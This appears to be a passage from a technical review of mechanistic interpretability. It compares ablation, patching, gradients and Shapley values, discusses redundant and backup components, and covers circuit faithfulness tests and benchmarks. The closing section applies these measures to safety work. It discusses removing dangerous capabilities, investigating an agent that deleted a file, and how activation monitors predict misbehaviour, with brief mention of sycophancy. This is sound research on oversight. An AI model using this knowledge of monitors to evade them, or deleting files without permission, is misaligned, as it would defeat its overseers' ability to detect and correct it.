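*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports something similar in models that answer questions about images. In Qwen-VL 7B, it identifies 21 heads that favour the model's prior knowledge over what the image shows. Of the answers that changed when the researchers removed all 21 heads, 85.5% stayed the same when they removed any one head alone. Removing single heads still lowered the logit margin of the prior answer by 0.2 to 1.7, so the heads' contributions were at least partly additive, although the unchanged answers alone would suggest redundancy.

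Saturation can also occur inside the model. If a later neuron has reached its ceiling and either of two inputs alone can keep it there, the inputs really are redundant for that neuron. Replacing accuracy or probability with the logit difference helps to distinguish this from saturation in the metric, because a pattern that the metric created should disappear.

The choice of baseline can make an active component look inactive. Suppose the network had another term, $4f$, with $f = 1$ in both runs. The gradient with respect to $f$ would be 4 and the other four scores would be 0, the same as for $e$. Ablating to zero distinguishes them because it lowers $y$ by 4 for $f$ but doesn't change it for $e$. This might explain a result in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer that makes predictions from tables. Among the heads with index 2 in each layer, ablation had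 its largest effect in layer 0, but patching had its largest effect in layer 6. A layer 0 head whose output is similar on both inputs could have a large effect when ablated but would have little effect when patched.

Small disagreements may just be noise, because every score depends on which prompts the researcher samples. Researchers can check this by computing the difference between the two scores on each prompt pair and seeing whether the average difference keeps the same sign when they resample the pairs. Numerical precision can also affect the scores. *HydraHead* (2026), which ranks heads by activation patching, warns that the low-precision number format bf16 can give different heads indistinguishable scores.

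### Removing pairs

If $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the effects of removing two components separately and $E_{ab}$ is the effect of removing both, their interaction is

$$I_{ab} = E_{ab} - E_a - E_b$$

| Pair | Remove the first | Remove the second | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, $b$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| $c$, $d$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| $u$, $m$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| $a$, $c$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

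A positive interaction points to redundancy, while a negative one could mean that both components are necessary or that one feeds the other. A researcher can distinguish the last two cases by removing one component while holding the other at its clean value. Removing $c$ still lowers $y$ by 1 when $d$ stays at 1, but removing $u$ has no effect when $m$ stays at 1.

Researchers don't always use the word "redundancy" this way. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) ablated attention heads and important MLP neurons in medical language models. In AlphaMed-8B, ablating both together had an effect 1.806 smaller than the sum of their separate effects, a shortfall of about 24%. The paper calls this redundancy because the effects overlap, but the shortfall is better explained by heads and neurons that form a chain or depend on each other than by backups. The finding is based on a single measurement,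 and the paper does not interpret the smaller interactions in the other models.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) used pairwise ablation to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It identified three heads as substitutes for one another. Two of them also had the strongest effects in their layer when removed alone, so they can't be exact duplicates like $a$ and $b$, neither of which has an effect when removed alone.

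Interactions may matter less for some groups of components. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured interactions in 184 pairs of neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 pairs in Qwen3-4B. It reports that the interactions were noisy and did not add up to a consistent correction, which supports ranking neurons by their separate effects. But the pairs came from the neurons with the highest individual importance, which are unlikely to include neurons with good backups.

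### Overdetermination and preemption

Noising applies what lawyers and philosophers call the but-for test, in which something counts as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The test fails when an outcome has several causes that are each enough to produce it. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so neither passes the test. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies the example to neural networks. *Actual Causation* (Andreas and Guenther, 2022) models overdetermination as an effect that occurs if either of two causes does, which is the same function as $a + b - ab$.

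In preemption, one cause acts and prevents the other from acting. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who is refused a loan because of her gender. Her credit is also bad, but the refusal comes before anyone checks it. Backup heads resemble Alice's credit, and a small network can represent them:

$$y = p + k, \qquad k = s(1 - p)$$

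Here $p$ is the primary component, $k$ is its backup, and $s$ is information from the prompt, which is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The primary component normally equals $s$, so the backup is 0 in both runs.

| Component | Gradient at the clean run | Direct effect | Noising | Denoising | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary, $p$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Backup, $k$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

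The primary component has the same scores as $a$ and $b$ except for its direct effect. A high direct effect with a low noising score therefore suggests preemption, although a later component that was already subtracting from the output can also produce this pattern.

The backup is harder to find because only its Shapley value clearly separates it from the silent component $e$. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, gradients and single-ablation effects in the intact model. It therefore removes the primary components first and measures how much each remaining component's ablation effect grows. In the small network, the backup's effect grows from 0 to 1, while an irrelevant component's effect stays at 0.

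In the John and Mary task, removing the three primary heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The best score computed from the intact model ranked the backups with an accuracy of only 0.665, where 0.5 is chance. The growth in each head's effect ranked them with an accuracy of about 0.94.

### What counts as a cause

Philosophers have proposed several ways to repair the but-for test. John Mackie suggested in the 1960s that many causes are INUS conditions: insufficient but necessary parts of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. For example, a short circuit can burn down a house only together with flammable material, and lightning could have started the fire instead.

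If we count the behaviour as present whenever $y$ is at least 1, the component $c$ is an INUS condition. It isn't sufficient alone, but it is a necessary part of the pair $c$ and $d$, which is sufficient. The pair isn't necessary, because $a$ could have produced the behaviour without it. Both noising and denoising give $c$ a score of 0, because removing it from the clean run only lowers $y$ from 3 to 2, and restoring it to the corrupted run leaves $y$ at 0. Restoring $c$ and $d$ together brings the behaviour back, so a low score in both directions doesn't rule out a causal role.

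In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl use equations like those above to define an actual cause, which is a cause of one particular event. They test whether the outcome depends on the candidate cause when some of the other variables are held fixed. In *Pearl on Actual Causation*, Hitchcock (2021) counts three related definitions in Pearl's work, and Halpern published a modified one in 2015.

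The definitions disagree about whether $a$ and $b$ are each causes. Suppose the event is that $a + b - ab$ equals 1 in the clean run. The earlier versions let us set $b$ to a value it didn't have in that run. With $b$ at 0, the event depends on $a$, so $a$ is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is $b$. Denoising $a$ makes the same comparison, because $b$ stays at its corrupted value of 0.

Halpern's modified definition allows the other variables to be fixed only at their actual values, as *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) explains. Since $b$ is actually 1, changing $a$ makes no difference, so $a$ alone is not a cause. The pair is the cause because changing both makes a difference. Each component is only "part of a cause", a notion that *What caused what?* (2017) attributes to Halpern.

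The modified definition gives the intuitive answer for preemption. The backup's actual value is 0. If we hold it there and remove the primary component, $y$ falls from 1 to 0, so the primary component is a cause. Halpern calls a variable held fixed in this way a witness. We measure a direct effect by holding every later component at its clean value, so the measurement is a but-for test with all of those components as witnesses.

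Andreas and Guenther argue that even sophisticated counterfactual definitions of causation can't handle a set of difficult cases that includes overdetermination and preemption. Their alternative, which is closer to denoising than to ablation, is to discard the information about whether the effect occurs and then check whether adding the cause makes the effect occur.

### Mueller's challenge and the responses to it

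Mueller argues that methods that remove one component at a time systematically miss redundant causes. Overdetermination is rare in everyday life, but an MLP layer has thousands of neurons acting at once, and some are likely to have similar effects. Mueller adds that missing even a few components could bias researchers' picture of what a model represents, because models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others.

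Another objection is that components of neural networks have continuous effects, so a redundant component should still have a small one. Mueller answers that researchers usually keep only the components whose effects exceed a threshold, so they treat a small effect as no effect. But he acknowledges that when several components have the same effect, their contributions are often additive, so each can be found separately. In 2024 he knew of examples of preemption in large language models but none of simultaneous overdetermination.

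There is still little evidence for simultaneous overdetermination. The OR connections that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small come close to being an example, but the OR labels are uncertain and the model is small.

Mueller also warns that causal dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but the boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive. Likewise, a network component can have a large effect on a later component that affects the output, yet have almost no effect on the output itself, so all the output-based scores may miss it.

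The remedy is to change the metric. An earlier study had found a feature in the small model Pythia-70M that helps continue numbered lists, but its circuit didn't show where the feature came from. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's own activation as the metric. This revealed a chain from features that detect particular numbers, to features that detect number sequences, to features that detect increasing sequences. However, tracing every such dependency would make the circuit too large to interpret.

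Mueller recommends combining ablation with its reverse (injecting a high activation where a component is normally inactive) and searching over groups of components. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) follow up on the group search in *Slaying the Hydra*. They patch groups of components while holding random sets of later components, called witnesses, at their original values, and average the results.

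In the John and Mary task, the backup heads scored 0.74 under ordinary noising and the primary heads only 0.14. With witnesses, the primary heads scored higher, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups. The backups' score of 0.74 shows that they aren't completely dormant in the intact model, so the example is not pure preemption.

Witnesses helped less in the full search for circuits. Holding all eligible later heads fixed worsened the results on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it made circuits more specific to their task, but removing those circuits did less damage. Searching over groups of heads instead of single heads was more reliable and improved the results on all three models. These findings support Mueller's recommendation to test combinations more than they support holding later components fixed as a general remedy.

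*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that overdetermination doesn't undermine mechanistic interpretability in principle, because every science that learns about causes by intervening has to deal with it. That seems right, but the problem remains in practice because a language model has far more combinations of components than anyone can test.

### Several measures on the same components

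Few studies compute more than two of these measures on the same components of a real model, and no published study appears to compare all five on a language model. Most comparisons test how well a method that needs little compute approximates one that needs much more, so they are designed to find agreement.

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka et al., 2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching for the heads of Llama-3.1-70B on a pattern-completion task. The two methods had a Pearson correlation of 0.983 and shared 95% of their top 20 heads. A few heads with large effects can dominate a Pearson correlation, so the methods could still rank the thousands of weaker heads differently.

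Direct and total effects can also agree. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a strong correlation between direct logit attribution and ablation for individual heads. *Successor Heads* (2023) found similar results for the direct and total effects of a head that helps with sequences such as days of the week. Upstream components and backups would make the two effects differ, so this agreement suggests that neither matters much for these heads on the text tested.

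Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, measured removal and recovery on the same sets of heads. They gave Pythia-410M prompts with different numbers of the symbols B and C and measured how the counts changed its preference between two answer words. To measure recovery, they replaced the heads' outputs with averages from prompts with the opposite count, in both directions. A score of 1 means complete removal on the first measure and an exact match on the second.

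When all the Bs came first, a single head scored 0.906 on removal and 0.974 on recovery. When the Cs came first, a set of 12 heads scored 0.655 and 0.759. Compared with a "sensitivity-only" method, choosing heads for both properties raised recovery by 0.083 to 0.111 in three of the four orderings, but lowered removal by 0.018 to 0.049. These differences are small, so the chosen sets behave more like $m$ than like $a$ or $c$.

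The scoring method can matter much more for necessity. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* selected some circuits with integrated gradients and others with relevance patching, then ablated them to zero. The average necessity score was 0.56 for the integrated gradients circuits and 0.11 for the relevance patching circuits.

Combining measures into one score can hide disagreement between them. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) selects the 20 heads with the highest combined necessity and sufficiency. In the small network, adding the noising and denoising scores gives 1 for each of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, so the total is the same for redundancy and joint dependence.

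Overlap between lists of top components can also mislead when several components have the same score. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared the top ten heads in different versions of a transformer trained to predict steps in proofs. The overlap was high when they broke ties by a fixed rule, but fell sharply when they broke ties at random. The same could happen when comparing two measures. In the small network, four components tie for first place on noising, so any list of the top two is arbitrary.

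Evidence on Shapley values is especially limited. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) compared them with gradient scores by removing heads from multilingual models. The Shapley ranking did only 0.6 points better on average across all levels of pruning. Its advantage reached 12.2 points when 44% of the model's capacity remained, but the gradient ranking did better once more than 80% of the heads had been removed. The comparison shows which ranking works better for pruning at each level, but not which heads the two measures disagree about or why.

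## Must a circuit be necessary, sufficient or both?

Researchers often assemble a circuit by scoring individual components, then test the circuit as a whole. They test sufficiency, usually by ablating everything outside the circuit, and necessity by ablating the circuit itself.

As for Shapley values, $N$ is the set of all components and $v(S)$ is the metric when only those in $S$ are intact. We can scale both tests by the gap between the intact model and the fully ablated one:

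$$\text{sufficiency}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(\varnothing)}{v(N) - v(\varnothing)} \qquad \text{necessity}(S) = \frac{v(N) - v(N \setminus S)}{v(N) - v(\varnothing)}$$

A circuit's necessity is 1 minus the sufficiency of everything outside it, so a circuit is fully necessary only if the rest of the model achieves nothing without it.

A network with four components shows how the two tests can disagree:

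$$y = (a + b - ab)(c + d - cd)$$

Each component is 1 when it works and 0 when ablated. The output is 1 if at least one of $a$ and $b$ works and at least one of $c$ and $d$ works.

| Circuit | Output of the circuit alone | Output of the model without it | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{a\}$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $\{a, c\}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $\{a, b\}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $\{a, b, c\}$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

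By symmetry, each component on its own scores 0 on both tests, so adding these scores gives 0 for every circuit in the table. Shapley values give each component 1/4, so $\{a, c\}$ and $\{a, b\}$ both total 1/2, although one is sufficient and the other is necessary.

Single-component scores do better than this in real models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by the effect of noising each one separately, then built circuits from the highest-ranked heads. Over fifteen combinations of model and task, these circuits averaged 0.64 for necessity and 0.59 for sufficiency on a measure that gives extra weight to small circuits. The researchers' own method, which searches over sets of heads, averaged 0.67 and 0.61 when they tuned it for each task. Single-component scores are therefore a reasonable way to propose a circuit, but only testing the whole set can show whether it is necessary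 or sufficient.

Searching for necessity can also produce a different circuit from searching for sufficiency. *Matryoshka attribution* trains a ranking of components for sufficiency. It repeatedly chooses how many to keep, ablates the rest, and adjusts the ranking so that the kept components preserve the behaviour. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' method trains for necessity by ablating the circuit itself. With one setting per model, their method did better on necessity in twelve of the fifteen cases, but worse on sufficiency in eight.

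*S^3martCirc* (2026) judges circuits by how much accuracy falls when they are removed. On the John and Mary task in a Llama model, removing its 35-component circuit lowered accuracy by 69%, while removing a larger circuit found with integrated gradients lowered it by under 6%. But as with single heads, a high necessity score can come from damage to components that many tasks share. To check that the damage is specific to one task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues subtract the average damage to other tasks. In Qwen3-1.7B, one gradient-based method matched the best methods on necessity for four of five tasks, but after this subtraction its score was negative on three tasks because it ranked many of the same heads highly for different tasks.

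### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria that their circuit for the John and Mary task should meet. They write $M$ for the whole model and $F(C)$ for the average logit difference when they keep circuit $C$ and replace every other head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names.

Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so the gap between their scores, $|F(M) - F(C)|$, must be small. The model's logit difference was 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. Its 26 heads, each kept only at particular token positions, made up 1.1% of all head-position pairs. But Wang and colleagues left every MLP layer intact. The model could not do the task when they ablated all the MLP layers after the first, so the heads are sufficient only when those layers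 are intact.

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to remain similar when both lose the same components. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small.

Suppose a model has two redundant components and outputs $y = a + b - ab$, and a researcher proposes the circuit $\{a\}$. When both components are active, the circuit and the model both output 1, so the circuit is perfectly faithful. When $a$ is removed from the circuit and the model, the circuit outputs 0, but the model still outputs 1 because $b$ is still active. The incompleteness score is therefore 1, as large as the model's whole output.

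Completeness includes both of the earlier tests as special cases. If $K$ is empty, the score is the faithfulness gap. If $K$ is the whole circuit, the score compares the fully ablated model with the model that has lost only the circuit, which is the test of necessity. Other subsets can reveal that a circuit omits a component the model uses, even when the circuit passes both tests. In the four-component network, $\{a, b, c\}$ is fully sufficient and fully necessary. Removing $c$ from the circuit leaves an output of 0, but removing $c$ from the model leaves an output of 1, because $d$, which the circuit omits, takes over.

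A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. The incompleteness scores were small when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads with the same function. They then searched greedily for the subsets with the highest scores, adding one head at a time, and found scores up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete. The highest-scoring subsets mixed heads from several classes in ways they could not easily interpret.

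Minimality requires every component $v$ in the circuit to matter in at least one context. There must be some subset $K$ of the circuit's other components for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The subset is there to protect redundant components. In the circuit $\{a, b\}$, removing $a$ changes nothing while $b$ is present. If $K = \{b\}$, removing $a$ lowers the output from 1 to 0, so $a$ belongs in the circuit. Every head in the John and Mary circuit had an effect of at least 1% of the model's logit difference for some choice of $K$, which is a fairly low bar.

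Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup name movers and the heads that oppose the right answer. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so anyone judging by faithfulness alone would have chosen it. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads easily showed that it was incomplete. However, the greedy search found similarly large failures in both circuits, so the full circuit did better only on the easier tests.

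### How the test changes the score

The 87% figure applies to one version of the test. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders tested the same circuit with different procedures. When they ablated the connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads, but still kept components only at their specified positions, the median score was well over 100%. Ablating at every position, regardless of the circuit's specification, gave consistently lower scores. The score also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the averages.

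The circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then took the circuit's average as a percentage of the model's. Taking the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a higher figure. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. The first method gives $1.75/2.05$, or 85%. The second averages 75% and 500%, which gives 288%. In the real data, a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

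Some of these differences arise because researchers are answering different questions. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from known instructions, so they knew exactly how it worked. It computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, and by this test the connection is not part of the circuit. Replacing the activation with zero destroys the position information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit under that ablation. Earlier researchers had concluded that three automatic search methods failed to recover the correct circuit, but they had searched with one kind of ablation and defined the correct circuit with another. When Miller and colleagues used the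 same ablation for both and made all three methods search over connections, every method recovered the circuit perfectly.

The choice of host run also affects whether a set of components counts as sufficient. A researcher can ablate everything outside the circuit in a clean run, or restore only the circuit in a corrupted run. In the earlier chain from $u$ to $m$, the circuit $\{u\}$ fails the first test and passes the second. Only the first test ensures that information from the clean prompt travels through the circuit alone.

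### Testing circuits against chance

A score of 87% is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Three of the tests are strict:

- Equivalence requires the circuit and the model to outperform each other about equally often across prompts.
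- Independence requires the model's scores after losing the circuit to be statistically unrelated to the intact model's scores.
- Minimality requires every connection in the circuit to matter more than irrelevant ones. To estimate the effect of an irrelevant connection, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and then cut one of the new connections.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
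|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in code documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| John and Mary | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (completing a date range with a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The induction and docstring circuits come from toy transformers, while the last two come from GPT-2 small, so no circuit from a full language model passed any strict test. Passing the equivalence and independence tests is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a circuit passes when the tests detect no difference or dependence, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real one.

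The circuits did much better in comparisons with random circuits. The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Removing any of the four trained circuits also did more damage than removing the same number of connections from elsewhere in the model.

The John and Mary circuit failed this minimality test even though Wang and colleagues had found it minimal. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its connections, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. The two findings are compatible because they use different definitions of minimality. Shi and colleagues cut each connection while the rest of the circuit was intact, so they would count both members of a redundant pair as unnecessary, while Wang and colleagues would keep both.

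Oddly, removing the John and Mary or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the whole model when the replacement activations came from corrupted prompts. Opposing components may explain this. Take the earlier metric $3a - 2c$, with $a = 10$ and $c = 4$. Ablating everything to zero lowers the metric from 22 to 0, but ablating only $a$ lowers it to −8, because $c$ still pushes it down. The circuit $\{a\}$ therefore has a necessity score of 30/22, or 1.36. In the experiments, the effect disappeared when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with zeros, and they conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

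### What the benchmark rewards

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), from Mueller and colleagues, tests sufficiency by replacing everything outside the circuit with activations from matched prompts. Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a fraction $k$ of the connections and $f$ is its sufficiency score, the benchmark's two metrics are

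$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well circuits perform the task, and higher is better, even when a circuit outperforms the model. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far circuits are from matching the model, so lower is better. With the metric $3a - 2c$, the circuit $\{a\}$ scores $f = 30/22$, or 1.36. The extra 0.36 improves the circuit's CPR but worsens its CMD.

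*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can also give a worse score to a method for correctly finding opposing components. A method that ranks components by the size of their effect, regardless of sign, may put a strong opposing component into a small circuit, which lowers $f$ and raises CMD. The objection is fair as a defense of the method's ranking, but a small circuit dominated by opposing components does behave differently from the model.

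The two metrics often favour different methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which three teams submitted eight methods. One submission discarded connections whose effects changed sign between samples of the data. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, it had a CPR of 1.22 and a CMD of 0.45, while ordinary attribution patching of connections had a CPR of 1.00 and a much better CMD of 0.09. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, a method that averaged the scores from four other methods had the best CPR, 2.43, and a CMD of 0.03. CMD is never smaller than the distance between CPR and 1 for the same series of circuits, so this method must have supplied different circuits for the two metrics. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner.

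Methods have made strong progress on CMD for simple tasks. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, several scored 0.02 or 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. The competition's best score on a set of difficult science questions in Llama-3.1 8B was worse, at 0.18. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported that relevance patching had the best CMD on three Llama-3.1 tasks and the second best on the other two.

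On CPR, *Matryoshka attribution* led the official leaderboard in September 2026 with an average of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Since the intact model scores 1, these circuits raised the logit difference several times as much as the full model did. The method trains its circuits to maximise that difference, so the score shows success at that task but is poor evidence that the circuits describe how the model normally works. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later compared the released *Matryoshka attribution* circuits with their own on the public test data. Averaged over twelve combinations of model and task, CMD was about 0.92 for the *Matryoshka* circuits and 0.24 for theirs.

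Both metrics also give most of their weight to large circuits. Half of the area comes from circuits with more than 50% of the connections, which do little to locate a behaviour. *Matryoshka attribution* notes that a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25 merely because its circuit grows to include the whole model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared two methods on subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. One recovered the behaviour with very small circuits, while the other recovered nothing until its circuit held about 1% of the components, and then overshot. CPR and CMD both rated the second method better. A summary that spaced the circuit sizes logarithmically and ignored overshoot rated the first better, by 0.76 to 0.59.

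### Many circuits can fit one behaviour

Even with an ideal metric, we would still have to search for the best circuit. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible sets of heads, too many to check one by one. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that for multi-layer perceptrons, many versions of the search problem, including finding small sufficient circuits and small necessary ones, have no efficient general algorithm unless P = NP. Many versions stay hard even when the network or circuit is restricted, or when an approximate answer is enough.

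They define a necessary circuit as one that shares at least one component with every sufficient circuit. In the four-component network, the smallest sufficient circuits are $\{a,c\}$, $\{a,d\}$, $\{b,c\}$ and $\{b,d\}$, so $\{a,b\}$ is necessary because it shares a component with each of them. Checking that a circuit is sufficient on one input takes a single run, but checking that it is necessary in this sense requires showing that no circuit without any of its components is sufficient, and there may be a huge number of those to check.

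These are worst-case results, so trained networks may be easier to search than the hardest possible ones. Adolfi and colleagues also identified easier problems, such as finding a sufficient circuit with at least one component that it can't do without. If components are removed from the full model one at a time, in any order, the behaviour is present at the start and absent once none are left, so it must fail at some step. The circuit just before that step is sufficient, and it needs the component removed next. Repeatedly halving the range of steps finds such a point among 144 heads in about eight tests. The rest of the circuit may still contain many useless components.

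Ordinary tests of a circuit cover only the prompts and replacement values that researchers try. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a method that can prove a circuit agrees with the model over a continuous region of inputs or a range of replacement values. The method also offers guarantees of minimality. Its experiments are smaller in scale and use vision models, so proofs of this kind are still missing for large language models.

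Showing that one circuit reproduces a network's behaviour doesn't rule out others. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained perceptrons on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate circuit. They found that several different circuits reproduced the behaviour of the same network, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. The search was exhaustive, so a better search method would not have reduced the number of valid answers.

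*CircuitKIT* (2026) found something similar in GPT-2 small when it compared six search methods on the John and Mary task by zeroing everything outside each circuit. One method's circuit had a perfect sufficiency score of 1.000, yet its top heads included none of the heads in the known circuit. The method with the greatest overlap recovered two thirds of the known heads but scored only 0.217. The known circuit could still be right, because Wang and colleagues found it using averages instead of zeros, and the two baselines can require different components.

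The prompts also affect which circuit a method finds. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits on variants of the same task. On ordinary two-person sentences in GPT-2, a circuit found using those sentences had a faithfulness of 0.07, while one found using a variant with letters scored 0.42. Neither circuit accounts for the behaviour well, but the gap shows that a method may not find the best circuit even for the prompts it uses. Different circuits may still share much of their mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits from different groups of inputs used their shared connections at similar, though not identical, token positions.

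### Small sufficient circuits or complete ones?

A small sufficient circuit is useful because researchers can concentrate on explaining a few components. If the circuit reproduces the behaviour with everything else ablated, the behaviour didn't need anything that varied outside it. Completeness is much more demanding because the circuit must match the model across millions of damaged versions that nobody will ever use, more than anyone can check. It can also require the circuit to include dormant backups, which contribute nothing when the model is intact.

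But the choice of a sufficient circuit may be arbitrary. If components $a$ and $b$ do the same job at the same time, $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$ are equally small and equally faithful, but each omits a component the model is using. Anyone who takes $\{a\}$ to be the whole mechanism will wrongly expect the behaviour to stop when $a$ is removed. Wang and colleagues want an explanation to include both components for this reason.

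The argument for completeness is strongest when the redundant components are all active, because leaving one out then misdescribes the intact model as well as the damaged one. If one component is a dormant backup, a circuit without it can accurately describe normal operation, though it will fail to predict what happens after damage. Sufficiency and necessity tests can't distinguish these cases, so researchers also need to measure what each component contributes in the intact model.

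Showing that a circuit is sufficient is enough to support the claim that it can produce a behaviour under the tested conditions. Calling it *the* mechanism also requires showing that it is necessary and seriously trying to find subsets of its components that reveal it as incomplete. This search can be informative without being exhaustive. The worst score Wang and colleagues found, 3.09, is a lower bound on how incomplete their circuit is, and it reveals a gap that neither the 87% faithfulness score nor the random subsets had shown.

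## Which measure fits which safety question?

Showing that a circuit is *the* mechanism of a behaviour takes several tests, but many safety decisions need only one measure, provided it's the right one. For example, a developer who plans to switch off a component needs to know what the model does without it, and doesn't need to know how much of the behaviour is attributed to that component.

| Question | Measure | What it leaves open |
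|---|---|---|
| Would the behaviour stop without these components? | Ablation of the whole set, with a search for backups | Whether the components are specific to this behaviour |
| Can these components produce the behaviour? | Denoising, or activating them where they are normally inactive | Whether the model normally produces it this way |
| What writes the answer on this prompt? | Direct effect | Where the information came from, and what would happen after removal |
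| What would a small change do? | Gradient | The effect of a large change |
| How should credit be divided? | Shapley value | Whether any one component is necessary or sufficient |

A developer who wants to be sure that a model can no longer help with a dangerous task has to account for backups. This means ablating the whole set of identified components, rescoring the rest, adding any whose effect has grown, and repeating until the behaviour is gone. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) uses a similar loop to look for neurons behind safe behaviour in models that process text and images. It replaces the activations of candidate neurons with averages, compares the effects with those of control neurons, and repeats the search to expose backups. Even a thorough search covers only the model's current weights, and further training might restore the behaviour.

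Ablation on ordinary prompts also misses a dormant feature that a rare prompt might activate. To test for this, researchers can supply the feature's active value, either by copying it from a run in which the behaviour occurs or by injecting a high activation. The model may never reach that state by itself, so after a positive result they should then look for real prompts that activate the feature.

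After an incident, investigators may want to know what led an agent to delete a particular file. Direct effects are a good starting point because they describe the run that actually happened, before any later component has responded to an intervention. But they identify only the last step. To find where the information came from, investigators can use the activations of the components responsible for that step as a new metric and work backwards, as Mueller did for numbered lists. They need a separate ablation before concluding that removing those components would have prevented the deletion.

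Gradients are suitable when the planned change is small, such as weak steering or a short training step. A larger change needs to be tested at its full size.

Shapley values are useful for dividing a total among components. Suppose a new version of a model refuses fewer harmful requests than the old one, and the developer wants to divide the drop among the layers. If each layer can be given either its old weights or its new ones, the layers' Shapley values add up to the whole drop. They don't show which layer to restore, because a layer assigned half the drop may recover none of it when restored alone.

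### Monitoring needs prediction

A monitor reads activations and raises an alert when they suggest that the model is about to misbehave. It needs a component whose activation predicts the misbehaviour, and none of the five measures tests for that.

Let $s$ be an internal state that causes a behaviour $y$, and let $r$ be a copy of that state that no later component reads:

$$y = s, \qquad r = s$$

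The copy $r$ predicts the behaviour perfectly, so it makes an excellent monitor. But its gradient, direct effect, noising score, denoising score and Shapley value are all zero, because changing $r$ cannot change $y$.

Conversely, a component with the same activation on every prompt may be necessary for a behaviour, but it is useless for monitoring.

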